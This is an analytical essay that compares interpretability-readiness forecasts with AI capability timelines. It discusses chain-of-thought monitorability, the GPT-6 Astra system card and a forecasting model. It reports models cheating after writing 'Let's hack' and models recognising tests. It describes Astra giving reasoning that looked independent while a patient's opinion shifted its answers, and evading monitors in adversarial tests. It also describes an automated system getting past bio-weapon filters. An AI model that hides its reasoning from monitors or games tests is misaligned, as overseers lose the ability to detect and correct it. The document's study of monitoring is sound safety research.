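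The blue teams' exercise now also has a more formal version, in which an AI agent investigates a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish to find out what is wrong with it. Agents equipped with the new tool did better than those using the comparison methods, and they could succeed without seeing the data used to misalign the model. The exercise went from teams of people to an automated benchmark in thirteen months, which is fast progress, although the faults were planted deliberately.

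A second line of work involves reading the concepts in a model's intermediate steps. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a study of what they call a "global workspace" in Claude, which holds concepts that don't appear in the model's output. The study introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in one set would change if each number in an earlier set changed slightly. The J-lens averages many of these tables from different positions in a text and uses the average to translate a layer's activity into concepts.

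The average gives every position equal weight, and some add enough noise to spoil it. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a version in *Circuits Updates* that sorts the activity into groups, calculates a separate table for each, and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. But the new version came only about three months after the original, which suggests that researchers can improve a tool quickly once they have tests for comparing versions.

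Nick Cammarata of Goodfire now thinks that most neurons in language models don't respond to a jumble of unrelated things. He helped propose the usual explanation for why they seemed to, which he now considers largely a mistake. In October he reported preliminary audits of an open model, Qwen3-32B, which are quoted in Zvi's *I Can See Everything*. About 90% of the model's neuron "poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output, counted separately) had one main function. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

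Some of Cammarata's examples are persuasive. People had long cited a neuron in an image model that seemed to respond to both cats and cars as proof that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata looked again and concluded that it responds to a V shape. In a language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr" and also to apparently meaningless strings in web addresses. He decoded the strings and found that they were "pr" words.

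Two people at OpenAI suggested that this might be a historic moment for the field, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, were reportedly much less enthusiastic. Zvi thinks the work is important but that it doesn't show anyone will soon solve interpretability. He also warns that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons being interpretable comes from comparing two different kinds of measurement.

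A rival company's research gives the claim some support. As part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. So neurons may well be easier to interpret than most people thought.

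Explaining 97% of the neurons could also leave many behaviours only partly explained. If a behaviour depends on 100 neurons and the unexplained 3% are scattered at random, the chance that all 100 have an explanation is about 5%. Researchers may not need to explain every one, but, as Nanda objected, nobody knows how many would be enough.

Cammarata answers that explaining one neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so the whole network may be easier to understand than any one part. If he is right, progress should speed up as the work goes on. He suggests, while calling the idea highly speculative, that interpretability might be far more tractable than people have assumed, "possibly in the near term". This is the closest the year's technical work came to a new forecast of when interpretability will be ready.

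### Whether AI will do the research

As of December 2026, the two ends of Amodei's range are 40 and 100 months away. If AI doubled the pace of interpretability research from today, they would move up to August 2028 and February 2031.

Researchers already use AI for parts of interpretability research. Anthropic has had models describe the features its tools find, Goodfire uses agents in its research, and Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent pick out some of the neurons in their study. No one has published a good measurement of how much time any of this saves.

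The clearest evidence that AI can speed up safety work comes from a neighbouring field. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways round the filters that stop people from using its models to make biological weapons, and compared it with the members of the public it pays to do the same. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filter, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, whereas people had taken weeks to months, and Anthropic met its goal almost three months early.

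An attack on a filter is fairly easy to score, so a machine can try many attacks and learn which ones work. Explanations are much harder to score. One agent might propose that a neuron tracks the satisfaction of finding a bargain, and another might agree, but both could be wrong about what the neuron makes the model do. Without a good way to check explanations, faster agents will mostly produce more unchecked ones.

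The same difficulty limits what anyone can conclude about interpretability from the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. People can mitigate a failure, making it rarer or less harmful, without finding out what caused it. A model might also stop misbehaving while the cause remains inside it. Shone and Dunlap found something similar when they tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Even if automated researchers are as reliable as the title claims, that doesn't mean they can explain a model. If they suppress symptoms well, people will have a greater need for tools to check whether the cause is gone.

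A real speed-up might not help the tools arrive in time either. Suppose the deadline is two years away and the tools are four years away. If AI doubles the pace of both capability and interpretability research, the deadline is one year away and the tools are two, so the tools are still late, but by one year instead of two. For the tools to arrive before the deadline, interpretability research would have to speed up more than twice as much as capability research. According to Zvi's *AI #193*, Anthropic warned in its share-sale prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. No company is known to have said anything similar about interpretability.

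Companies can also change the balance by reassigning staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no separate figure given for interpretability. But if Ho's guess of 150 specialists was about right, even 20 of those employees working on interpretability would have increased the world's total by 13%. The delay itself matters much less, because six weeks is trivial for a tool that might not be ready until 2035, though it would be useful for one that needs only another six months.

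### Why readiness dates are hard to test

Capability forecasters can debate time horizons, but interpretability researchers have no comparable measure of progress. They count features, neurons or planted faults, and none of these counts measures how much of a model's behaviour people understand.

Estimates of how much of a network people understand can depend heavily on the unit counted. Amodei's figures imply that researchers had found at most 3% of a model's features, while Cammarata's imply that they can already explain more than 90% of its neurons. Someone extrapolating from features would therefore think the work had barely begun, when neurons would suggest it was nearly finished. There may also be no fixed total to aim for, since Ho concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will ever be able to explain.

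Detection rates better describe what people want the tools to do, but checking whether a tool finds "most model problems" requires knowing how many there are, including those nobody has found. Researchers can plant faults and count how many the tool finds, but this gives a detection rate only for the planted faults. Suppose a tool finds 18 out of 20 of them, and Anthropic then runs it on a new model that has ten faults of its own. If the tool finds three, the staff won't know about the other seven and may reasonably believe that they have caught about 90% of the problems.

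Researchers have found it easier to agree on what they don't know. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is the joint work of more than two dozen researchers, including Nanda and Lindsey. A shared list of problems helps people decide what to work on, but it can't show how close the field is to finishing, because the problems differ in size and solving one often uncovers others.

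In 2025, Amodei argued against a law requiring companies to scan their models, because it wasn't clear what they should have to do. His own forecast is similarly unclear. If by April 2035 a tool had diagnosed many faults in an advanced model but missed a serious one, people could disagree about whether it had come true.

Anthropic's goal for attacking its own filters shows that a company can do better. In February, Anthropic said what the system would have to beat, and in October it could report the result. A readiness forecast could be nearly as definite. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2028, auditors who don't know which models have been tampered with will identify the fault in nine out of ten of the tampered models and wrongly flag no more than one in twenty of the others. Such a forecast would tell people little about faults that arise without tampering, but they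 could check it. Nobody is known to have published a forecast for interpretability that is nearly as specific.

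## When models may become harder to read

All the margins so far assume that models stay about as easy to study as they are today while researchers improve their tools. If models instead become harder to understand, researchers face a second kind of deadline, the date after which understanding them takes much more work. This date could come before any dangerous capability.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in *Science* in June 2026 that AI may become harder to understand. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they worry that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in repeated cycles, so performance can improve while people understand less of what produces it. They call this operational opacity. They also describe interactional opacity,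 in which agents talking to one another may drift away from language people can follow. Agents that stay with someone for a long time also build a detailed picture of that person's preferences and fears, so AI gets better at understanding people even as they lose their understanding of it. Models that recognise a test may give the answers its designers expect. People may also lose interest in understanding AI as they get used to relying on it.

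Horvitz and West say that AI systems that help build other systems should produce explanations people can examine. They also want researchers to study groups of agents, encourage forms of communication people can follow, and test models in more realistic conditions. Partial understanding can help people catch a risk before it is too deeply embedded to undo, so Horvitz and West don't ask for complete understanding.

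The argument, as TechRadar reports it, doesn't include an estimate of how many years the window will last. Some of the trends also have little to do with interpretability. For example, an agent doesn't become harder to inspect because it has learned what its user fears. The drift away from readable language is the most relevant trend, because companies already rely on reading what their models write.

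### Why the written reasoning helps

Leading models usually write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Its *monitorability* is how well an observer can use it to predict or detect the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that checking this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and answers alone.

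The classic case for relying on a model's written reasoning is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper's argument rests on how transformers, the design behind nearly all leading models, work. A transformer produces each piece of text by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can't travel back down the stack, so the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning the model can do in a row. To reason further, it has to write something and then read it back in at the bottom. The text serves as working memory, and any long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through it.

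People may not be able to understand a model's written thoughts, because in principle the model could use ordinary words with private meanings. But models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, and by default they use words much as people do. They also tend to write their thoughts down even when they don't need to. Models that cheat have often written things like "Let's hack" before doing so.

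Reading a model's written reasoning gives an incomplete view, and Korbak and colleagues did not claim otherwise. Some of the reasoning happens inside the model's layers, so the visible part can look harmless when the rest isn't. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning at all. They recommended reading the text in addition to doing other safety research, and warned that the opportunity might not last. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that November, Korbak (2025) listed four threats that "could close this window".

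### How it can be lost

Training is one reason models may become harder to read. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks safe, it may learn to write safe-looking reasoning without behaving any differently. Training a model to give pleasing answers may also change its reasoning, because the same network writes both. Developers can also put pressure on a model's reasoning by mistake, as Anthropic did, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026.

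Leaving the reasoning text untrained is also risky. If developers reward only correct answers, training does not particularly favor reasoning in good English, and with enough reinforcement learning the text may drift into something people can't read. Developers can therefore lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning whether or not they train the text, and Korbak and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how much training pressure on the text was safe.

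A different design could let models reason without writing text. In a *looped transformer*, also known as recurrent depth, information goes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. The intermediate results are lists of numbers, which researchers sometimes call "neuralese". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reports that looped models have matched ordinary ones in studies while using 50–90% less computing power, which is a strong reason to build them.

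Models may also stop needing written steps because they get better. A more capable network can solve in one pass a problem that used to take a page of working. This loss of readable reasoning may be the hardest to prevent, because it comes from the improvements companies are trying to make.

### What OpenAI found in Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease "substantial" and describes the tests that measured it.

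OpenAI gives Astra a task and then asks a second model, the monitor, how Astra behaved. For example, researchers may add a hint to a problem and ask the monitor whether the hint changed Astra's answer. The score combines how often the monitor detects the behavior it is asked about with how often it avoids false alarms.

Monitors that saw only the written reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. When researchers compared reasoning of the same length, the gap mostly closed on longer texts. It persisted in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In the health test, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while monitors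 that saw everything generally did worse on Astra.

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute also measured two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such instructions (UK AI Security Institute) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

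The first row covers instructions such as "use only lowercase letters", and its figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, or fragments of words. These instructions are harmless, but a model that can follow them while reasoning might also be able to write reasoning that misleads. The last row suggests that Astra can do much more without writing anything down, though the institute warned that this figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

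OpenAI cautions that its findings about Astra evading monitors come largely from adversarial tests, in which researchers told it to do so. That is a fair caution, since such tests show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. But the instruction doesn't explain the decrease, because Astra also scored worse on the standard tests, which didn't include it.

OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning when a task forces it to write that reasoning down, so the risk may be mostly limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning. But the 30.9-minute figure suggests that there are many more such tasks now than there were a few months earlier.

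OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model more likely than Sol to respect safety and security limits. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, the monitor raised 34 serious flags against Astra and 73 against Sol. Some of that drop could be due to the monitor missing more problems, but to explain all of it, the monitor would have to catch problems in Astra at less than half the rate it did in Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes the related complaint that OpenAI's evidence of good alignment rests partly on reading the same text that has become less informative.

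Outside evaluators who rely on summaries of a model's reasoning may lose the ability to follow it before the developer does. The UK AI Security Institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with unclear meanings. But the ordinary user interface provides only summaries, and up to 80% of these were missing on some long simulated hacking tasks.

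### The argument over the cause

Whether the next model will be worse depends on the cause. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure from grading the chain of thought. That doesn't guarantee that no grader ever saw the text, and it doesn't cover indirect pressure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to separate the text they train from the text they leave alone.

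Astra also uses recurrent depth, which caused alarm when The Information reported it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in Astra is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", so the recurrence adds fairly little unseen reasoning. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, then described the change as only a minor increase. Kahn reports that the critics' more lasting worry is that competitors will copy the technique and take it much further.

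OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to Astra's greater capability. It found that models that can do more without written reasoning also have more control over the reasoning they write. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this is probably not the full explanation. Its guess is that Astra's general ability would have put the maths figure at five to nine minutes, so something else must account for the rest, perhaps the loop, a change in training or contaminated test problems.

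OpenAI's explanation, that greater ability caused the decline, is the more worrying one because it implies that every better model will probably be harder to monitor, whereas the company could correct a training mistake in the next model. If that explanation is right, the commentator thinks reading the chain of thought is unlikely to remain an effective safeguard for another year, and might not last six months, unless developers actively improve it. Counted from September 2026, that puts the deadline between March and September 2027, or three to nine months from now. This is one person's judgement with no published model behind it, but it is the only known estimate of when this deadline will arrive. The AI 2027 scenario, a story about how events might go, also has models begin to reason in neuralese in March 2027.

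The maths result can also be used to estimate a rough date. Suppose a model's written reasoning stops being useful once the model can do eight hours of human work without writing anything. Going from 30.9 minutes to eight hours takes about four doublings, which gives January 2028 if each takes four months and around the end of 2028 if each takes seven. If contamination inflated the score and the true figure is seven minutes, the first date moves nine months later and the second fifteen months later. The doubling times come from METR's very different tasks, and the eight-hour threshold is arbitrary. The estimate depends heavily on when a model counts as no longer readable, which nobody has defined.

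### Whether the decline will continue

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) writes that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". His statement deserves weight because he is in charge of the research, but the public evidence for a lasting trend is thin. The broad decrease in monitorability comes from comparing two models. Control over the chain-of-thought text has risen across three models, all from one company. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, earlier Claude models already had much more control than OpenAI's, so Astra may partly have reached a level that another company's models already had. Running the same tests on later models, such as November's GPT-6.2 Astra, would provide better evidence than any argument about the cause.

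Korbak and colleagues suggested that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and go back to an earlier version of a model if it becomes less readable during training. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds that a developer could train a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. That would help only if people could check the translations.

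OpenAI says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The company hasn't said publicly what that limit is. Competition makes such promises hard to keep, since a company that gives up readability could save a lot of computing power. Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects poor monitorability to hold back responsible developers quite soon, and the commentary argues that careless ones will face the same problem, because few customers want a system that nobody can supervise. That seems plausible for faults that customers notice, but much less so for the rare, hidden ones that people most want to catch.

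Researchers could still use probes and other methods that read a model's internal activity, including the new ones from 2026, if the model stopped writing out its reasoning. OpenAI names monitoring of this activity as a possible replacement for reading the text. Even a looped transformer produces numbers that researchers can record. But the more reasoning a model does in those numbers, the more the tools have to explain, and they are not yet reliable on current models.

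A company that abandons a readable design could also return to one later. Alex Mallen, whose reaction appears in *Astra is hard to monitor*, thinks companies would have to give up a huge amount to switch back once groups of agents talk to each other in neuralese. They would have to give up more the longer they had built on an unreadable design.

### What this does to the window

With the agents already at work, people can manage without interpretability largely because the agents' reasoning is readable. Investigators relied on that reasoning, for example, to find out what happened at Hugging Face. If the written reasoning stops being informative in September 2027, people will need another way to understand what agents do, even if AI is no more dangerous by then.

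That leaves about nine months, compared with about a year and a half until Kokotajlo's April median for an automated coder. The tools that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours should start to help between June 2027 and June 2028, which is between three months before September 2027 and nine months after it. If the text fails in March 2027 instead, even the earliest tools would be three months late. Amodei's full scan would arrive years after either date, by his own forecast.

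Losing readable text could also delay interpretability tools, because researchers could no longer check what a tool finds inside a model against what the model writes. Suppose a dangerous capability is six years away and the tools will be ready in five. If losing the text adds two years to the research, the tools will be ready a year after the capability arrives instead of a year before, even though the capability forecast hasn't changed.

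If interpretability tools are needed before either event, the deadline is whichever comes first, which will tend to be earlier than a forecast of one event alone suggests. If a dangerous capability and the loss of readable reasoning each have a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and the two are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one will arrive in that time. They probably aren't independent, because more capable models need less written reasoning. A stronger link would bring the chance closer to 50%.

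This link also makes it hard to combine the earliest date for losing the text with the latest dates for capability. Someone who expects machines to match people at every task only in 2042 presumably expects slow progress, and if greater ability makes models unreadable, the text should also stay useful for longer. Slowing AI development would then delay both deadlines. It would do less to prevent a change of design, because a company could adopt a heavily looped model to save money without making it more capable.

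## Putting the estimates on one scale

The forecasts so far predict different events and were made in different months, so the easiest way to compare them is to count the years each one leaves from 4 December 2026. Several have moved since the summer. Between July and late October, the Metaculus median for "weakly general AI" moved about one year earlier, to 3 September 2027, and the median for the "first general AI system" moved about two years earlier, to 8 November 2030. In November, Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, moved their date for AI that can replace a company's researchers to 2027. Zvi gives no median for that event, but he gives 2027 a bit less than a 50% chance and would be surprised if nothing close had arrived by the end of 2028, so his median is probably in 2028.

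Two more forecasts fall in the longer part of the scale. In *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay from earlier in 2026, Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for "transformative AI". He means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

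| Forecaster | Event | Date made | Median | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | October 2026 | September 2027 | 0.7 |
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI that replaces a company's researchers | November 2026 | during 2027 | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| Zvi | AI that replaces a company's researchers | November 2026 | 2028 (implied) | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | 1.6 |
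| Cybernews poll | AGI, as good as a well-trained person | October 2026 | end of 2029 | about 3 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2030 | 3.6 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2026 | November 2030 | 3.9 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2026 | 2038 | about 12 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2042 | about 16 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2025 | 2045 | about 19 |
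| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, better than top professionals in every desk job | spring 2026 | 2047 | about 21 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, better than top professionals in every desk job | spring 2026 | 2050 | about 24 |

In the summer, this table would have shown a range of roughly "two to twenty years," with Kokotajlo's 1.6 years as the shortest entry. The autumn forecasts have lowered the short end to about one year. The two automated-coder dates are out of date, because the people who gave them now expect a harder milestone in 2027, but they still show how much two colleagues can disagree.

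Each date is a deadline for interpretability only if the event beside it is what makes interpretability necessary. Someone who thinks developers must be able to interpret a model before it takes over AI research has about a year if Lifland's group is right, regardless of the expert panel's forecast for desk jobs. Someone who thinks the need begins when machines can do every task has about sixteen years, and could agree with Lifland's group about AI research without changing that number.

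### Where the spread comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland are the clearest example of two people disagreeing about the same event. They work on the same model and define an automated coder the same way, but their median forecasts in April were two years apart. The AI Futures Project's update that month moved both dates about a year and a half earlier, so the new evidence barely changed the gap between them.

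The group's August update gives Lifland's reasons for forecasting later dates than the model does. He adds time because the model may contain unnoticed mistakes and because he suspects that a shortage of good training data will slow progress. Kokotajlo mostly accepts the model's results. Lifland had made the same kind of adjustment to the group's previous model. It predicted superhuman coders in December 2028, while he preferred 2030, and in August he thought 2030 looked like the better guess.

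The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters also gave close answers, three years apart on an identical question. The gaps are at least as large when the same group forecasts different events. Metaculus's two dates are a little over three years apart, down from four in July, and the AI Impacts respondents put "every task" and "every occupation" 56 years apart.

Metaculus's forecasters also expect superintelligent AI about 28 months after the weaker kind of general AI. They expect the weaker kind in September 2027, which would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before they expect the first general AI system. This date is approximate because medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, someone who picks superintelligence as the trigger, which ought to give a late deadline,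 could get an earlier one from these forecasts than someone who picks general AI.

Definitions probably don't explain nearly all of the spread, because forecasters can also disagree widely about the same event. Kokotajlo and Erdil both forecast in 2023 when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and Kokotajlo's median at around that time was 2027. Erdil has moved earlier since then, but his date for nearly the same event is still 2045. So two well-informed people can differ by eighteen years or more. The people who agree closely are colleagues, or members of panels run by the same institute, so their agreement is weak evidence that definitions cause most of the differences. No one is known to have asked the same group about both Metaculus's general AI and the expert panel's AGI, so nobody can say how much of the twenty-year gap between those forecasts comes from the people and how much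 from the wording.

Even a single team can get different dates from different methods. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when AI will replace researchers. Their full model gave February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the present speed-up. Extending the trend in staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

The spread also depends partly on when someone checked the forecasts. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, October 2032 in July 2026 and November 2030 three months later. Two articles that quoted the site correctly, one this summer and one this autumn, could therefore give dates two years apart. The median on the easier question in Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, went from October 2027 to August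 2028 and back to September 2027 within about a year. Some of the forecasts may also be out of date. A quarter of the probability on the easier question fell before 23 September 2026, which has now passed, so either some forecasters think a system already qualifies or they haven't updated their answers.

Forecasters also make different assumptions about politics. Until August, some members of the AI Futures Project were forecasting what would happen if companies went as fast as the technology allows, while the group's published notes implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns. The group has now settled on the first approach. A Metaculus forecaster who expects governments to step in would presumably give a later date, even if she agreed with Lifland about the technology.

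Finally, people who are asked how long we have may subtract different things before they answer. Suppose testing an interpretability tool on real systems takes two years. Someone who accepts Metaculus's 3.9 years might say we have nearly four years, or that the research has to be finished in just under two. The same subtraction only shortens sixteen years to fourteen, so testing time matters most to people who already think there is little time.

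### How a bet became a projection

Forecasts also change when people repeat them. Amodei bet on five to ten years. The Federation of American Scientists memorandum cites only his essay, but says that "AI companies project" that it "could take 5–10 years to reliably understand model internals".

The most obvious problem with the paraphrase is that it attributes one man's estimate to an industry, but the change in tone may mislead people more. Amodei was being optimistic. He had just written that recent progress made him feel close to cracking interpretability, and he was betting that it would happen within ten years. "Could take 5–10 years" sounds like a warning about delay, and a reader could easily take five years as the minimum.

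The memorandum also left out his condition that the bet applied to the field's current trajectory. This condition is especially important here because the memorandum recommends government funding for faster research. If the funding sped up research, the estimate of five to ten years would no longer apply. The memorandum also changed what he was forecasting from diagnosing problems to understanding a model's internals, which could take much longer.

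The memorandum's margin of minus three to minus eight years comes from comparing this figure with human-level AI "by as early as 2027". But the memorandum also reports that company heads and independent researchers expect AI to equal or surpass people "within the next decade". A 2035 deadline would fit that passage and make the margin zero to plus five years, so the memorandum's conclusion that interpretability is behind depends on using the earlier date.

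Amodei's capability forecasts are easy to oversimplify in the same way, because "Amodei says 2027" doesn't distinguish his best guess from his early case. Ord's essay for Forethought quotes him as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely" to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he wrote that it would "possibly" arrive by then, and almost certainly by 2030. In his interpretability essay, he wrote "as soon as 2026 or 2027".

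Repeating the estimate again could add an error even if the number were copied exactly. Someone who writes today that interpretability is "five to ten years away" moves Amodei's range from 2030–2035 to between the end of 2031 and the end of 2036, a 20-month delay that no evidence supports.

### The chance that the tools arrive in time

A simple model can show what the chance of having the tools in time depends on. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the inputs.

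Suppose the median readiness date is seven years away, and the readiness date and the deadline both follow lognormal distributions, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. An event with a median of four years is then as likely to happen within two years as to take more than eight, which gives the long tail of late dates that such forecasts usually have. The width of each distribution is its standard deviation on the log scale. For the tools, a width of 0.5 gives about a two-thirds chance of being ready in 4.2 to 11.5 years. For the deadline, the width is 0.9, so if the median is four years away, there is the same chance that the deadline falls 1.6 to 9.8 years from now.

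- chance in time = Φ( ln(D ÷ R) ÷ √(0.9² + 0.5² − 2 × ρ × 0.9 × 0.5) )

D is the median deadline, R is the median readiness date, and ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two waiting times. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For a four-year deadline with no correlation, ln(4 ÷ 7) is −0.56 and the square root is 1.03, so the chance is Φ(−0.54), or 29%.

| Median deadline | Chance in time, dates independent | Chance in time, correlation 0.6 |
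|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11% | 4% |
| 4 years | 29% | 22% |
| 12 years | 70% | 77% |
| 20 years | 85% | 93% |

Even if the deadline is estimated at two years, the tools have some chance of being ready in time, because the deadline may come later than expected and the tools earlier. Uncertainty about the deadline raises that chance when the deadline is expected before the tools, and lowers it when the tools are expected first. With a four-year estimate, the chance is 29%, but it would be only 13% if the deadline were certain to arrive in exactly four years. With a twenty-year estimate, the chance is 85%, and it would be 98% if the deadline were certain.

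The two dates probably move together, so early tools usually come with an early deadline and late tools with a late one. This lowers the chance of having tools in time for a team whose tools have a median date three years after the deadline. That team needs early tools and a late deadline, and correlation makes that combination rarer, so the chance in the four-year case falls from 29% to 22%. With a twenty-year deadline, the main danger is late tools and an early deadline. Correlation makes that combination rarer too, so the chance of having tools in time rises.

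A median of seven years is slightly pessimistic. It gives a 64% chance that the tools are ready by April 2035, the end of Amodei's range, and few people would call that a strong bet. If "strongly" means 80%, the median must be about five and a half years, and the chance of meeting the four-year deadline becomes 38%.

The standard matters much more than that. A modest monitoring tool with a median of one year, and the same spread, would meet the four-year deadline 91% of the time. Two people who agree on every capability forecast in the table could therefore give estimates of 29% and 91% if one requires a full scan and the other requires only a monitoring tool.

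### Whose forecast to use

Anyone who has to act on these forecasts could follow one person's, which at least keeps the event, the assumptions and the date together, but it is hard to know whom to choose. Karnofsky argued in *AI Timelines* in 2021 that no established field of experts studied the question. He thought that relying on AI researchers alone would be like relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, because they know part of the picture but forecasting is a different activity. He was trying to persuade people to take the prospect of transformative AI seriously, and he gave it about a 50% chance by 2060, which is later than every median in the table.

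Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one of the most alarmed forecasters, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member. Speaking for himself, he sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Six months doesn't belong in the table, because a reasonable chance isn't a median. According to the article, even among people who worry about such risks, most expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

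These forecasters also rely on the same evidence. Many of them shortened their dates in November, mainly because of METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic, so their revisions are not independent of one another. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks some of the evidence, read naively, points to extreme superintelligence within a year, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better data.

Averaging forecasts of the same event is sensible because it makes a reader less dependent on any one person. It makes no sense for the whole table, because the average of a date for automated coders and a date for every desk job doesn't forecast either event.

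Even with a single event, the result depends on whether one averages the deadlines or the chances of meeting them. Suppose someone thinks three forecasters are equally likely to be right, and their median deadlines are 2, 4 and 20 years. The average of those medians is 8.7 years, and in the illustration above, with independent dates, an 8.7-year deadline gives the tools a 58% chance of being ready in time. But the chances for the three separate deadlines are 11%, 29% and 85%, which average 42%. The 42% figure is the right one, because the extra time in the twenty-year forecast doesn't help if the deadline turns out to be two years away.

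Ord thinks people should hold broad timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. He argues that too many smart, informed people disagree for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. To be confident, you would have to assume that you see more clearly than your peers, and about half the time they see more clearly than you. Individual forecasters are also unsure. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave it a 10% chance of arriving within a year and a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years. His median of four years would have been a poor summary of his view. Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

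Ord doesn't think this uncertainty is a reason to relax. A minister who hears that experts are uncertain may pick whichever date suits the budget, which Ord compares to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it probably won't clear until the event is imminent.

Ord recommends a mixture of projects, including some that are useful only if there is enough time. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in the next five years, so a project that needs five years keeps about 80% of its value. That is a much smaller discount than people tend to assume. For a five-year interpretability project, the discount depends heavily on the deadline. In the illustration, the chance of finishing first is 94% if the median deadline is twenty years away and 40% if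 it is four. Even 40% may be enough to justify the project, since Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the next one.

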